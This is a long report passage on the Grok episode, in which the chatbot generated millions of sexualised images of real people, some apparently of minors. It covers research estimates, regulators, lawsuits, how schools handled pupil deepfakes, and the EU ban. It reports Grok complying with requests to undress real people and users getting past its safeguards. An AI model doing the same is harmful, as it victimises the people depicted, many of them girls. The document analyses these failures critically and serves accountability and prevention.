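The misuse had started earlier. Common Sense Media (2026) dates the first sexual fakes from Grok's X account to the summer of 2025. That August, xAI added an adult mode, marketed as "spicy", to Grok's separate website. In *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), Stanford policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn said a reporter had interviewed about a dozen xAI workers months earlier and learned that users were often requesting AI-made CSAM. If that is right, xAI had plenty of warning.

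Requests to Grok surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a joke picture of himself that it had made. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two young girls, generated on 28 December. But the chatbot generated the apology in response to a user's prompt, so it is not evidence of what anyone at xAI thought. The company replied to Reuters with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". On 3 January Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. His statement treated the problem as user behaviour, which is still the company's main defence.

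On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X restricted image generation through Grok's X account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) estimates that verified users had made only 22% of the images before that, so the restriction shut out most people, but anyone who paid could still use the tool. Around 14 January, X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use the account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, that rule applied in every country, while a broader block on generating such pictures applied only where they were illegal.

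The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half around New Year to below 10% by 13 or 14 January. Most of the fall therefore came before the second announcement. A paywall mainly reduces the number of images, not the proportion that are sexual, so xAI had probably already tightened its filters.

Neither step covered Grok's own app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that people could still make sexual content in private. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation had linked the app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. In its own statement, reproduced in *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026), the foundation more carefully reported that people on a dark web forum said Grok had made the images. Those people may have been boasting or wrong about the tool, but the foundation did consider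 the images criminal.

The fixes on X had gaps too. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* reports that on 9 January its analysts took 15 minutes to find two methods people were using to get CSAM from Grok. Five days earlier, X had publicly promised to act against illegal content.

### How many images were there?

| Source | Period | What it checked | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
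| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 or 9 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Same | Same | Sexualised images of likely children | 0.5%, or 23,338 |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
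| Bouchaud | Same | Same | People who looked 18 or younger, however dressed | 2% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | 50,041 conversations | Sexualised edits that a user explicitly requested | 2.94–3.05% |

The two headline figures, 1.8 million and 3 million, are closer than they look because most of the gap comes from what each group counted. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over the images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample and scaled it up to the 4.6 million images that Grok made in its slightly longer period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Applying the newspaper's 41% to that larger total would give 1.9 million, so the extra days explain less than a tenth of the gap. The rest arises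 because the centre also included men and children, and counted an image if it showed a person in swimwear.

Counts per minute vary even more, from about one to 190. The lowest comes from the detection company Copyleaks, which called its estimate conservative and counted only the images it saw in the stream it observed on 31 December. Reuters reporters watched X for ten minutes and saw 102 attempts to put people into bikinis. Grok fully carried out about one in five, or two a minute. The centre's 190 a minute is an average for everything the account posted. Common Sense Media cites nearly 6,700 requests an hour, about 112 a minute. These figures can all be accurate, because anyone watching part of a feed misses most of the posts.

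None of the January estimates measures whether the people pictured had consented. Some users presumably altered pictures of themselves, or of people who do not exist. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) offers indirect evidence: 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok were to someone else's post. But that figure covers every kind of request, including questions about the news.

Conger and colleagues compare Grok's total with a large forum for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At 200,000 images a day, Grok passed that number in just over five hours. The comparison gives a fair idea of speed but not severity, because the forum's videos were pornographic and many of Grok's pictures showed swimwear.

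### How many showed minors?

The researchers had to judge age by appearance because the real ages of most people in the pictures were unknown. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample of 20,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* describes the analysis as AI-assisted, and a spokesperson told South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* that people had reviewed the sample. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone means the scaled-up total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age could move it further in either direction.

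Bouchaud, who works for AI Forensics, used a Google model to estimate ages, and it classified 2% of the images, around 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. He checked those by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing. That is 0.15% of his sample, less than a third of the centre's rate. His period ended on 1 January, just as the surge began, and he checked only the pictures the model had flagged as young, so he would have missed any teenager it misclassified as an adult. The 2% is not a rate of abuse imagery, because most of those pictures were not sexual and some showed 18-year-olds, who are adults.

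The 23,000 figure has also been overstated. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. The centre claimed only that the images were sexualised and appeared to show children. A picture of a child in a swimsuit can fit that description without legally being CSAM, although a prosecutor might well argue that a stranger's request for it shows a sexual purpose.

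Most of the sexualised pictures of minors that Bouchaud examined showed teenagers, nearly all of them girls, who had posted photographs of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless. Other users then replied with sexual requests. Among those users whose profile picture showed a face, 83% looked male. Bouchaud could not tell whether any were classmates of the teenagers, so the episode shows that a pupil could have done this with an ordinary social media account, but not how many did.

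### What continued after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, studied Grok's account after X made its changes. They collected about two million public conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image made by Grok. An AI model retrieved the pictures for 50,041 of these and flagged 2,643 as cases where a user had asked for a sexualised edit of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher reviewed all the flagged cases and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Leaving out 57 users who wrote as if they were the person shown lowers the share to 2.94%.

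This 3% does not show that X had almost solved the problem, because it is not comparable with January's 41% or 65%. The study required an explicit request about a real person, while the January estimates counted any sexualised picture. The study also has no data from before the restrictions, as Fontana and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show a fall. AI Forensics used roughly the same measure before and after the restrictions, so its figures are better evidence of a fall.

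The 3% could be too low. The pictures in 1,436 conversations had disappeared by the time the researchers tried to load them, perhaps because X had removed the abusive ones. Even if all of these had been abusive, the rate would be 5.8%. Software can also overcount. More than 40% of the model's alarms turned out to be false when a person checked them, which is a reason for caution about any estimate that relies on software alone.

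The study has a large gap for schools because it did not record the age of the people targeted. It did record their apparent gender, and 81% looked female. It classified 23% of the targets as private individuals, but the model assigned people's public roles correctly only about half the time.

The requests came from 839 users, and the nine most active were responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases. X could have prevented most of those 300 or so pictures by suspending the nine accounts after their first few requests, without improving the image model.

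### What have regulators and courts found?

Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission has yet decided whether X broke the law over Grok. Ofcom's investigation, opened on 12 January, concerns X, not xAI. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that British online safety law covers what users share with one another and what they find by searching. A picture that a chatbot makes for one person in private usually falls into neither category, so Ofcom could not investigate the making of illegal images on the standalone Grok service. It could consider only whether that service needed age checks for pornography. The main British investigation therefore does not cover pupils who used Grok's app instead of X.

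Ofcom also tested the product itself. Digital Policy Alert lists a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok in February and March, and Ofcom's *Transparency notice* says its own researchers would carry out the audit using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed.

By October, Ofcom had found that some unverified accounts could access pornography on X, and X had fixed the fault. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) notes that the fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, and makes no finding on the duties to protect children. The investigation now focuses on illegal content, including CSAM and intimate images. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Reuters tested Grok and found that it still made sexualised pictures when users said that the person had not consented, according to The News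 International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, opened a separate investigation on 3 February into whether X and xAI used people's personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful edits. This may be the more useful case for victims of the standalone app, because data protection law applies whether or not anyone shares the result. Spain's agency used data protection law in the Almendralejo case.

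The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January, after ordering X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one it rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X had to cover it in the reports, but the Commission has not ruled on this. The episode also hastened the EU's ban on nudification tools, though Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the old ones.

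Some governments acted faster. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened an investigation two days later.

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product, and that weak protection was "not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Oregon alleges that they misrepresented Grok's safety and hid known risks. xAI's successor, SpaceXSI, replied that the users responsible had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

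No court has tested either account, but the company's is hard to reconcile with what researchers saw in January. AI Forensics found that users did not need workarounds because simple, direct requests worked. The company may be describing a later period, or the smaller group who sought more extreme material. Virginia's claim about motive is harder to assess. On 6 January, X's head of product celebrated record use of the site without mentioning the pictures, but this does not prove that anyone planned the increase in traffic.

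A survivor of child sexual abuse has proposed a class action in California alleging that xAI let Grok make CSAM and trained it on the results, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the claim is true, blocking new requests would not be enough to repair the model. In July xAI sued a man in South Carolina, accusing him of using Grok to make CSAM, in its first such case against a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was then also defending itself against people who blame the company. Both xAI and the people suing it could be right, since the law can hold a user responsible for a picture and a vendor responsible for a badly protected product.

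### What do other large vendors promise?

In January, Pfefferkorn thought xAI stood out among the bigger companies, and she described the others as more cautious about legal risk and bad publicity. She also expected any company that allows adult content to struggle with the same boundary. Sexual material attracts paying customers, and OpenAI had already announced plans for erotic chat.

The vendors' descriptions differ mainly in where a check happens. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it described a classifier that sorts uploaded photographs by whether they show a realistic adult, a realistic child or neither, so that stricter rules can apply to children. According to Google's instructions that year for developers using its Imagen models, pictures of people showed only adults by default, and developers had to change a setting to include children. OpenAI's check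 is closer to the school problem because it examines the photograph a pupil would upload, while Google's setting governs what the model draws.

SpaceXSI says that Grok's protections should block requests for "explicit images of minors or real people". The word "explicit" makes that promise narrower than X's January rule, which also covered revealing clothing, so a tool could keep the promise and still produce an image of a classmate in underwear.

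These are all statements of intention, and they may not cover products that other companies build on the same models, such as the small developers' apps in the app store tests. To compare vendors properly, an outside tester would have to send each one the same requests, using photographs of consenting adults, and repeat the test on apps that use their models.

### What could an audit have caught?

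Testing before release would very probably have exposed the basic failure. If Grok complied with one request in five, as Reuters found, a tester making 20 independent attempts would have had a 99% chance of at least one success. The test would have taken an afternoon and required photographs of a few consenting adults. Testing with minors is much harder because American law makes no general exception for testers who produce CSAM, but a vendor already has good reason to delay the launch if its tool will undress an adult on request. Testers can also check, without generating any images, whether software recognises a teenager's age from an ordinary photograph.

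Fontana and colleagues found that many requests were for small edits that look innocent on their own and become abusive only when applied to the photograph. A filter that checks only the wording will miss these, and so will an audit that tests only blunt requests. Auditors would have to judge the finished picture against the original, decide beforehand whether swimwear counts as a failure, and test every way of reaching the model. An auditor who tested only the X account in late January would have reported a large improvement while the app and website were still producing worse material.

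Product choices that no test of the model would reveal also contributed a great deal to the damage. xAI could have sent the results privately to the person who asked, or released the feature to a small group first. It could also have let users request edits only to their own posts, which would have stopped most of the requests that Bouchaud saw under teenagers' photographs. A determined user could still have saved a girl's picture and uploaded it again, but fewer people would have joined in. An auditor who examines only the model has no reason to ask about these choices, so the audit needs to cover the product as customers will use it.

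Outsiders could count the pictures Grok posted in public replies, and almost everything known about the scale of the episode comes from those pictures. If xAI had made the results private, fewer people would have seen each fake, but researchers could not have measured the problem and many victims would never have learned of it. A vendor that keeps output private should therefore have to give auditors access to its records.

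X has resisted giving researchers that kind of access. Fontana and colleagues applied for data in late 2025 under an EU rule meant for research into platform risks, and X refused. They instead collected the conversations through ten accounts of their own, probably in breach of X's terms. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, into sexualised images on the site.

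Monitoring after release matters as much as the test beforehand. The number of images rose fourteenfold within nine days, which even a crude alarm on daily volume would have detected. X took just over a week to impose its first restriction, and by the newspaper's estimate, each day of delay added another 200,000 sexualised pictures of women. Removal was also slow. Of the 101 sexualised images of likely children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, 29% were still on X on 15 January. Before launch, an auditor could set time limits for imposing restrictions and removing images, and require the vendor to switch the feature off if it misses them.

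## What do schools do when it happens?

When pupils report a fake nude, the school often doesn't have the picture. The girls have usually only heard about it, the boys who have seen it don't want to get into trouble, and the app may have deleted it. Several schools have wrongly dismissed reports as rumours because they couldn't find the picture.

### Westfield, New Jersey

Girls at Westfield High School reported the images on 20 October 2023. The district says it investigated at once, told the police and offered counselling to the whole year group. The principal wrote to parents that she believed the images had been deleted and were no longer circulating, though a school can rarely check this.

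Francesca Mani, who was 14 at the time, said the school called the girls to the office over the loudspeaker but took the boys out of class privately. Her mother said she was told that one boy would get a one-day suspension. The district treats pupils' punishments as confidential.

The authorities did not prosecute. According to a civil complaint by one of the girls, they cited the difficulty of getting evidence from the suspects' devices, and neither they nor the school established how far the pictures had spread. Her lawsuits are against a classmate and a toolmaker, so they won't settle whether the school acted properly. Mani and her mother campaigned for a new law, and New Jersey made harmful deepfakes a crime in April 2025.

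### The Louisiana middle school

At about 7 a.m. on 26 August 2025, three girls told a counsellor at Sixth Ward Middle School that boys were sharing fake nudes of pupils. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) reconstructed the day in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*, partly from a recording of a later disciplinary hearing. The principal questioned pupils, but nobody admitted anything. The sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing, because the boys were using Snapchat, where messages disappear after viewing. One of the girls, aged 13, came back in the afternoon and asked to ring her father, which she says staff refused.

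The principal checked again at two o'clock and still found no pictures. About fifteen minutes later the girl got on her bus and saw a boy showing them to a friend. A photograph taken on the bus supports her account, and the superintendent later said a video showed at least six pupils passing the images round. The girl slapped the boy, two classmates joined in, and she then punched and stamped on him.

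A video of the fight reached Facebook, where most people wanted the attackers punished. Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office's *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information* (2025), a joint statement with the school district, explains that officers responded to the video by getting search warrants for phones and accounts. In those searches, they found AI-generated nudes of eight pupils and two adults. The proof that the girls had told the truth therefore came from an investigation into a fight that one of them had started.

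Detectives charged one boy on 15 September with ten counts of unlawfully disseminating AI images, according to the Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office's *Sheriff Webre Provides Update on Sixth Ward Middle School Investigation* (2025). They charged a second boy in December and decided not to charge the girl. The school district had already sent her to an alternative school and moved to expel her for 89 school days, and a disciplinary panel agreed. Her father says she skipped meals there and stopped doing her work until he got her treatment for depression and anxiety. On 5 November the school board let her return immediately on probation, but it kept the expulsion on her record, her family told KPEL 96.5. The district won't say whether it punished the boys, and her lawyer knows of no punishment for the boy on the bus.

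CBS News reported that the family planned to sue in federal court. The district says it followed its procedures, and the superintendent told the board that people can be "both victims and perpetrators". He has a point, since the beating was serious, but the decision to put her on a bus with the boy she had accused that morning is harder to defend. The joint statement argues that officials had seen no sign of possible violence and therefore had no reason to delay the end of the school day. But they could have sent one of the two pupils home another way without delaying anyone else.

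Louisiana has since passed a law on deepfakes in schools, in force from 1 August 2026. It bans pupils and staff from using a deepfake against a pupil with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate, or to spread or sell it maliciously, according to the Louisiana State Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 496 (SB 346)* (2026). A boy who says he meant it as a joke may have a defence. The act also lets the state education board write rules for schools. A girl in the same position today would depend mostly on what those rules require schools to do in the first few hours.

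### Radnor, Pennsylvania

On the evening of 2 December 2025, five first-year girls at Radnor High School heard that a boy in their year had made sexual videos of them. Their parents emailed the school the next morning, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026). The district says it contacted the police and child welfare authorities on the day it spoke to the families.

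The school treated the girls less well. Parents had asked the school to contact them before any interview, but the male assistant principal questioned their daughters alone. O'Halloran (2026) took the title *Mom, they think I’m lying* from what one girl, in tears, told her mother on the phone afterwards. A father said staff had fetched the girls from class when everyone already knew why. The boy had stayed at home.

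The principal told one family that the school had no authority over pupils' phones. But 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* reports that the boy had messaged friends about the app and said he was using a school-issued device. American schools generally have more freedom to search their own devices than pupils' phones, so the school may have been able to read those messages.

Police never found the videos. The parents say police told them the boy admitted making some videos of the girls dancing in bikinis, but he no longer had the app on his phone. The parents believe the videos were much more explicit, and say police did not subpoena the app's maker or any social media company.

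On 16 January the district told families that a pupil had made classmates' photographs appear to "move and dance", and that no evidence shared with police showed "anything inappropriate". A week later police announced that they had charged a juvenile with harassment after investigating possible sexualised imagery. The district's statement may have been literally true, since nobody had been able to give police a video, but most parents would have understood it to mean that nothing sexual had happened.

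In the nearby Council Rock district, boys reported images to their principal on 14 March 2025, and parents say the school waited five days to call the police. Police then subpoenaed Snapchat, obtained images of eleven victims and learned that a second boy was involved. In both Council Rock and Louisiana, investigators with legal powers found pictures that the schools did not have. The failure to find any pictures in Radnor is therefore weak evidence about what the boy there made.

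Radnor's school board changed its policies in April 2026 to class nonconsensual use of generative AI as sexual harassment when the content is sexualised or intimate, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor school district has banned ‘nonconsensual use of generative AI’* (2026). New regulations in May required the district to consider who should be present at interviews, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor school district is looking to enlist outside experts* (2026). The district also planned an outside review for the summer and autumn. One board member wanted an outside law firm to run future harassment investigations, because the district's own lawyer has a reason to side with the district. An outside firm would be less dependent on the district, though the district would still be paying it.

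### Extortion and the school website

In late 2025, blackmailers targeted a British secondary school with AI-made images of its pupils. This was a different problem because they threatened the school as well as the children. Such blackmail requires photos of pupils' faces and a link between them and a school, and many schools publish both on their websites.

British child-protection advice has long been to avoid printing a pupil's full name beside a photograph. That makes it harder for a stranger to trace one child, but it does little against someone threatening a whole school, who doesn't need names. The case is a good reason for schools to go further by taking down old galleries, choosing pictures in which faces are small or turned away, and explaining the risk when they ask parents for consent. Some children will be sorry to lose a photograph of a prize or a match they were proud of. These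 changes would also do little to stop classmates, who can copy pictures from social media, as the boys in Almendralejo did.

### How prepared are schools?

*Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reported in November on a new EdWeek Research Center survey, which found that many educators still know little about the risk of deepfakes. The fullest figures on what schools have in place date from the summer of 2024, when Laird and colleagues found that about six in ten teachers had not heard of their school giving staff any policy on intimate images, real or fake. Only 13% said their training had covered whom to tell if a pupil receives a deepfake of another pupil, and 9% said it had covered how to talk to the families.

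Pupils knew even less about where to get help. Only 15% said their school had explained whom to tell, and 10% said it had provided resources for each of the following: getting counselling for victims, reporting to the police and removing images. Pupils are unlikely to ask for help they don't know about, though some schools may offer services that pupils hear about only when they need them.

Schools tend to write rules after an incident. Among teachers who knew of a sexual deepfake at their school, 54% had received a policy, compared with 25% of other teachers. Some of that gap could instead arise because schools with a policy are better at noticing cases. Schools don't have to write a policy from scratch. EdCal's *Survey* (2025) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology has written a model policy that schools can put in their handbooks and notices to parents.

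Punishment is more common than support. Of the teachers who knew of a sexual deepfake at their school, 38% said that when a pupil was caught sharing it, the school referred them to the police, 33% reported a long suspension and 21% an expulsion. Only 3% reported no consequences. These percentages come from about 110 teachers, so the true figure for police referral could be anywhere from 29% to 47%. They also cover only pupils who were caught, and just 34% of all pupils surveyed thought their school was good at catching those who share deepfakes.

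### Why pupils keep quiet

Only about a third of the teenage victims in Thorn's 2024 survey had reported the person responsible to their school. Laura Tierney, whose company advises schools on social media, said many children fear their parents will overreact or take their phones away (Hollingsworth, 2026, *AP report*). Taking a teenager's phone to protect her also cuts her off from friends who might support her, so it can feel like a punishment for telling.

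Another reason is the fear that adults won't believe them. The Louisiana principal told the disciplinary hearing that "kids lie a lot", and Council Rock parents say school leaders warned their daughters against spreading rumours. Some reports must be false or exaggerated, and a principal has to be fair to the accused, but she can do that without deciding on the first day whether the girl is telling the truth.

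Classmates may warn schools earlier than victims, who are often the last to know. Boys reported the images in Council Rock, and anonymous tips reached the authorities in Radnor. Schools would probably hear sooner if they promised to protect anyone who speaks up and not to punish pupils merely for receiving a picture.

### What the law requires of schools

In the United States, schools' main duty comes from Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. It covers schools that receive federal money, which means every public school and some private ones. Each administration issues its own guidance, but Education Law Center's *Title IX Prohibits Sexual Harassment at School* (2026) stresses that only the statute and the formal regulations have the force of law. A federal court struck down the 2024 regulations in January 2025, so the 2020 regulations apply again.

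Under the 2020 regulations, a school must respond once any employee knows of possible sexual harassment. It has to offer the girl support even if she files no complaint. A formal investigation begins when she or her parents file a complaint, or when the school's Title IX coordinator signs one. Radnor parents say the district told them to file their own complaints, which left out the coordinator's power to start the process. The school may pause briefly for a police investigation, but Laird and colleagues point out that calling the police does not end the school's duty to respond.

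Schools often say that they can't act because a pupil made the picture at home. The Supreme Court limited their power over off-campus speech in 2021, in *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.*, but it said schools may still have reason to regulate serious bullying or harassment of particular people. Under its new regulations, Radnor claims authority over off-campus conduct that "materially and substantially disrupts" the school, and the chair of the board's policy committee thinks a case like this would nearly always qualify. She is probably right, since the girls have to sit in every class with pupils who have seen the pictures.

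It is much harder to win damages from a school. Since a 1999 Supreme Court ruling, a pupil has had to show that the school was "deliberately indifferent" to known harassment so severe that it cut her off from her education. A school can respond clumsily and still avoid liability. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026), two young women sued a Utah district in October 2026 over nude and fake photographs that boys had shared, and they allege that the principal told one family not to "ruin these boys' lives". If a court accepts that account, the remark could be evidence of indifference, but the women would still have to prove the other parts of the test.

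State law requires teachers to report suspected child abuse, but the definition of abuse can exclude what one pupil does to another. Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania received a tip about nude images in November 2023 and never told the police, who heard about them from parents in May 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the district attorney decided the school had not been legally required to report the tip. The state senate voted unanimously in November 2025 for a bill to close that gap, and the bill was before the House in February 2026.

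Families have sued the school anyway. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports that at least 59 girls were depicted. The school has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it met its legal duties, according to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026). It may be right about the reporting law at the time, but that law required little of it.

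English schools have more detailed instructions. Statutory guidance, *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, requires each school to have a designated safeguarding lead, a senior member of staff who handles such reports. Under separate government advice on shared nudes, other staff should pass reports to the lead and should not view, copy or delete the picture, or ask the child to delete it. The lead must immediately involve the police or children's services in certain cases, including those with an adult, blackmail or a child under 13. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own guidance.

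### A sound response, in order

The girl's safety and dignity come before proving that the picture exists. Staff should contact her parents before a formal interview, unless that would put her at risk, and let her choose an adult to sit with her. They should also keep her apart from the suspected maker in lessons and on the way home. In Radnor and Council Rock, parents say, schools told the girls they could use quiet rooms or leave class early, which puts the inconvenience on the victim. American rules limit what a school can impose on a boy before investigating, but the school can usually change his seat or his bus.

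Next, the school should preserve evidence without copying the image. A teacher who photographs the screen or forwards the picture to a colleague may be creating or distributing CSAM. Staff can write down who saw the picture, on which app, when, and from which account. They can ask pupils not to delete anything, and should leave searching phones to the police. Tierney similarly advises pupils to note who is spreading an image but not to download it. If the school owns a device, it can secure it and lock the account.

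The school should call the police the same day. American police, unlike schools, can require a company to preserve an account's records for 90 days while they seek a warrant or other court order. With each day of delay, the makers may delete files and the app may automatically erase messages. The school should also tell its safeguarding lead or Title IX coordinator, and child welfare authorities where the law requires it.

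Once the evidence is recorded, someone should help the girl get the picture removed. Under-18s can use Take It Down, run by NCMEC, or Report Remove in Britain. Take It Down hashes the picture on her own device, so she doesn't have to send it to anyone, but she does need a copy. If she has only heard about the picture, she can't use that method, and the police or the platform will have to find it.

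Families also need an accurate message. Without identifying anyone, a school can say that it has received a report of AI-generated sexual images, that the police are investigating and that pupils must not share the images. It should avoid calling the report a rumour. If it tells families that nothing was found, it should also say what nobody was able to search.

Discipline comes last because it takes the longest to do fairly. The school should not let the accused boy carry on as normal in the meantime, but a quick suspension is not enough while the girl still lacks support and the picture is still circulating.

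### Police, discipline or education?

The case for involving the police is strongest during the investigation, because only they could get the Snapchat records in Council Rock and the phones in Louisiana. Calling them does not have to end in a conviction. Police in England and Wales can record an offence by a child and take no further formal action if that would not be in the public interest. American juvenile systems often let a child complete a programme instead of going to court. Schools that hesitate to call the police for fear of ruining a boy's life are making a decision that others can make later with better evidence.

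A prosecution can still be right, particularly if a boy targeted many girls, used threats or carried on after a warning. It is also a way for the state to acknowledge publicly to the victims that the wrong was serious. A criminal case does not have to end in custody. Two boys who made hundreds of images at the Lancaster school were put on probation and ordered to pay $12,000 in restitution. But offences written for adults who trade abuse images can carry lasting consequences, and a boy of 14 may not have understood what he was doing. Many young suspects told police in Seoul that they had not.

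Parents are wary of prosecution as well. In the 2024 survey, only 17% favoured referring a pupil to the police for a first offence and 27% for a second, yet 77% thought it important for schools to help victims report to the police. Perhaps parents imagined their own child as the culprit when asked about referral and as the victim when asked about reporting. Both answers can be respected if the victim and her family have a real say in what happens after the report.

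School discipline has a different purpose, which is to let everyone keep learning. Whether the boy is still in her class may matter more to the girl than how many days he spends at home. Both boys in Council Rock moved to other schools, though a lawyer for the families says this took formal demand letters. Exclusion can also harm the pupils who are excluded. Hollingsworth and Brook note that suspended and expelled pupils tend to get lower grades and graduate less often. Many of them were already struggling, so the punishment can't explain all of that. But the concern applies to boys who make fakes as much as to the girl in Louisiana, and a transfer with continued teaching seems better than sending a boy home with his phone.

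Education is the only one of the three that can work before there is a victim, but schools have done little of it. In the 2024 survey, 13% of pupils said their school had explained that sharing these images harms the person shown, and 13% said it had explained that sharing them can bring severe penalties. Some adults worry that lessons will advertise the tools. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told The Philadelphia Inquirer that hearing about the tools could lead some children to seek them out, but that after the publicity around Grok, the reasons to teach may outweigh that risk. A lesson can explain the law, the harm and how to report a picture without naming any app.

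## What does the law now require of toolmakers and platforms?

For a long time the law, like schools, mostly dealt with a fake image after it was made, by punishing whoever made or shared it. Since 2025 lawmakers have also put duties on companies. The European Union bans certain tools, American federal law makes platforms remove images that victims report, and a British act of 2026 aims to do both. Australia's online safety regulator has relied mainly on powers it already had.

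### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Negotiators added the bans to a regulation that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act and postpone some of its deadlines. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) calls this addition the "Grok amendment".

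Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* starts its timeline of the bans on 13 March 2026, less than nine months before they applied, which is quick for EU law. Members of the European Parliament approved the package containing the bans by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act*. The vote is weak evidence of support for the bans because it also covered the postponed deadlines and new rules for machinery.

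The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. The NCII ban covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The CSAM ban takes its definition from a 2011 directive and makes no exception for consent. That definition is close to Spain's, so some nudified pictures of pupils fall outside it. The NCII ban should cover many of those pictures, because it protects people of any age and its list of intimate parts is longer.

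The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the list in its recitals, the explanatory notes that come before the articles. The recitals also exclude cartoonish pictures and partly nude pictures that don't show intimate parts. The ban on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) therefore probably doesn't cover the swimwear pictures that made up much of Grok's output in January.

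### When does a vendor break the ban?

The Act calls a company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name a "provider". A provider can break the ban by offering a system intended to make the forbidden material, or by offering, without proper safeguards, a system built for something else that foreseeably produces such material.

A dedicated tool fails the first question because its purpose is nudification. A vendor might answer that it serves only adults who agree to appear in the pictures. Under the recitals, such a vendor should collect the consent of the person depicted and be able to demonstrate it. Having the user tick a box marked "I have permission" would hardly be enough, because the consent must come from the person depicted. Consent is irrelevant if the material is CSAM.

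For a general-purpose image tool, an authority would first ask whether the forbidden output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, abilities or features. The output must also be possible without significant technical modification. It would count if ordinary users can get it repeatedly, but not if it was a single freak result. Since January 2026, no company that sells an editor for photographs of people can plausibly claim that it did not foresee such output. Most of the face-swap apps in the test reported by Indicator would probably meet this condition too, if they are still on sale in the EU.

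The authority would then look at the safeguards. Examples from the European Parliament and Council include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished pictures, and using systems that detect abuse and let people report it. A vendor doesn't need all of these, but its safeguards must be reasonable for its system, match the state of the art, and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the forbidden output. They must also withstand the simple tricks that users can be expected to try, and the vendor must correct misuse that it sees or hears about. The Polish developer met this last requirement by tightening a clothes-fitting app on the day researchers reported it.

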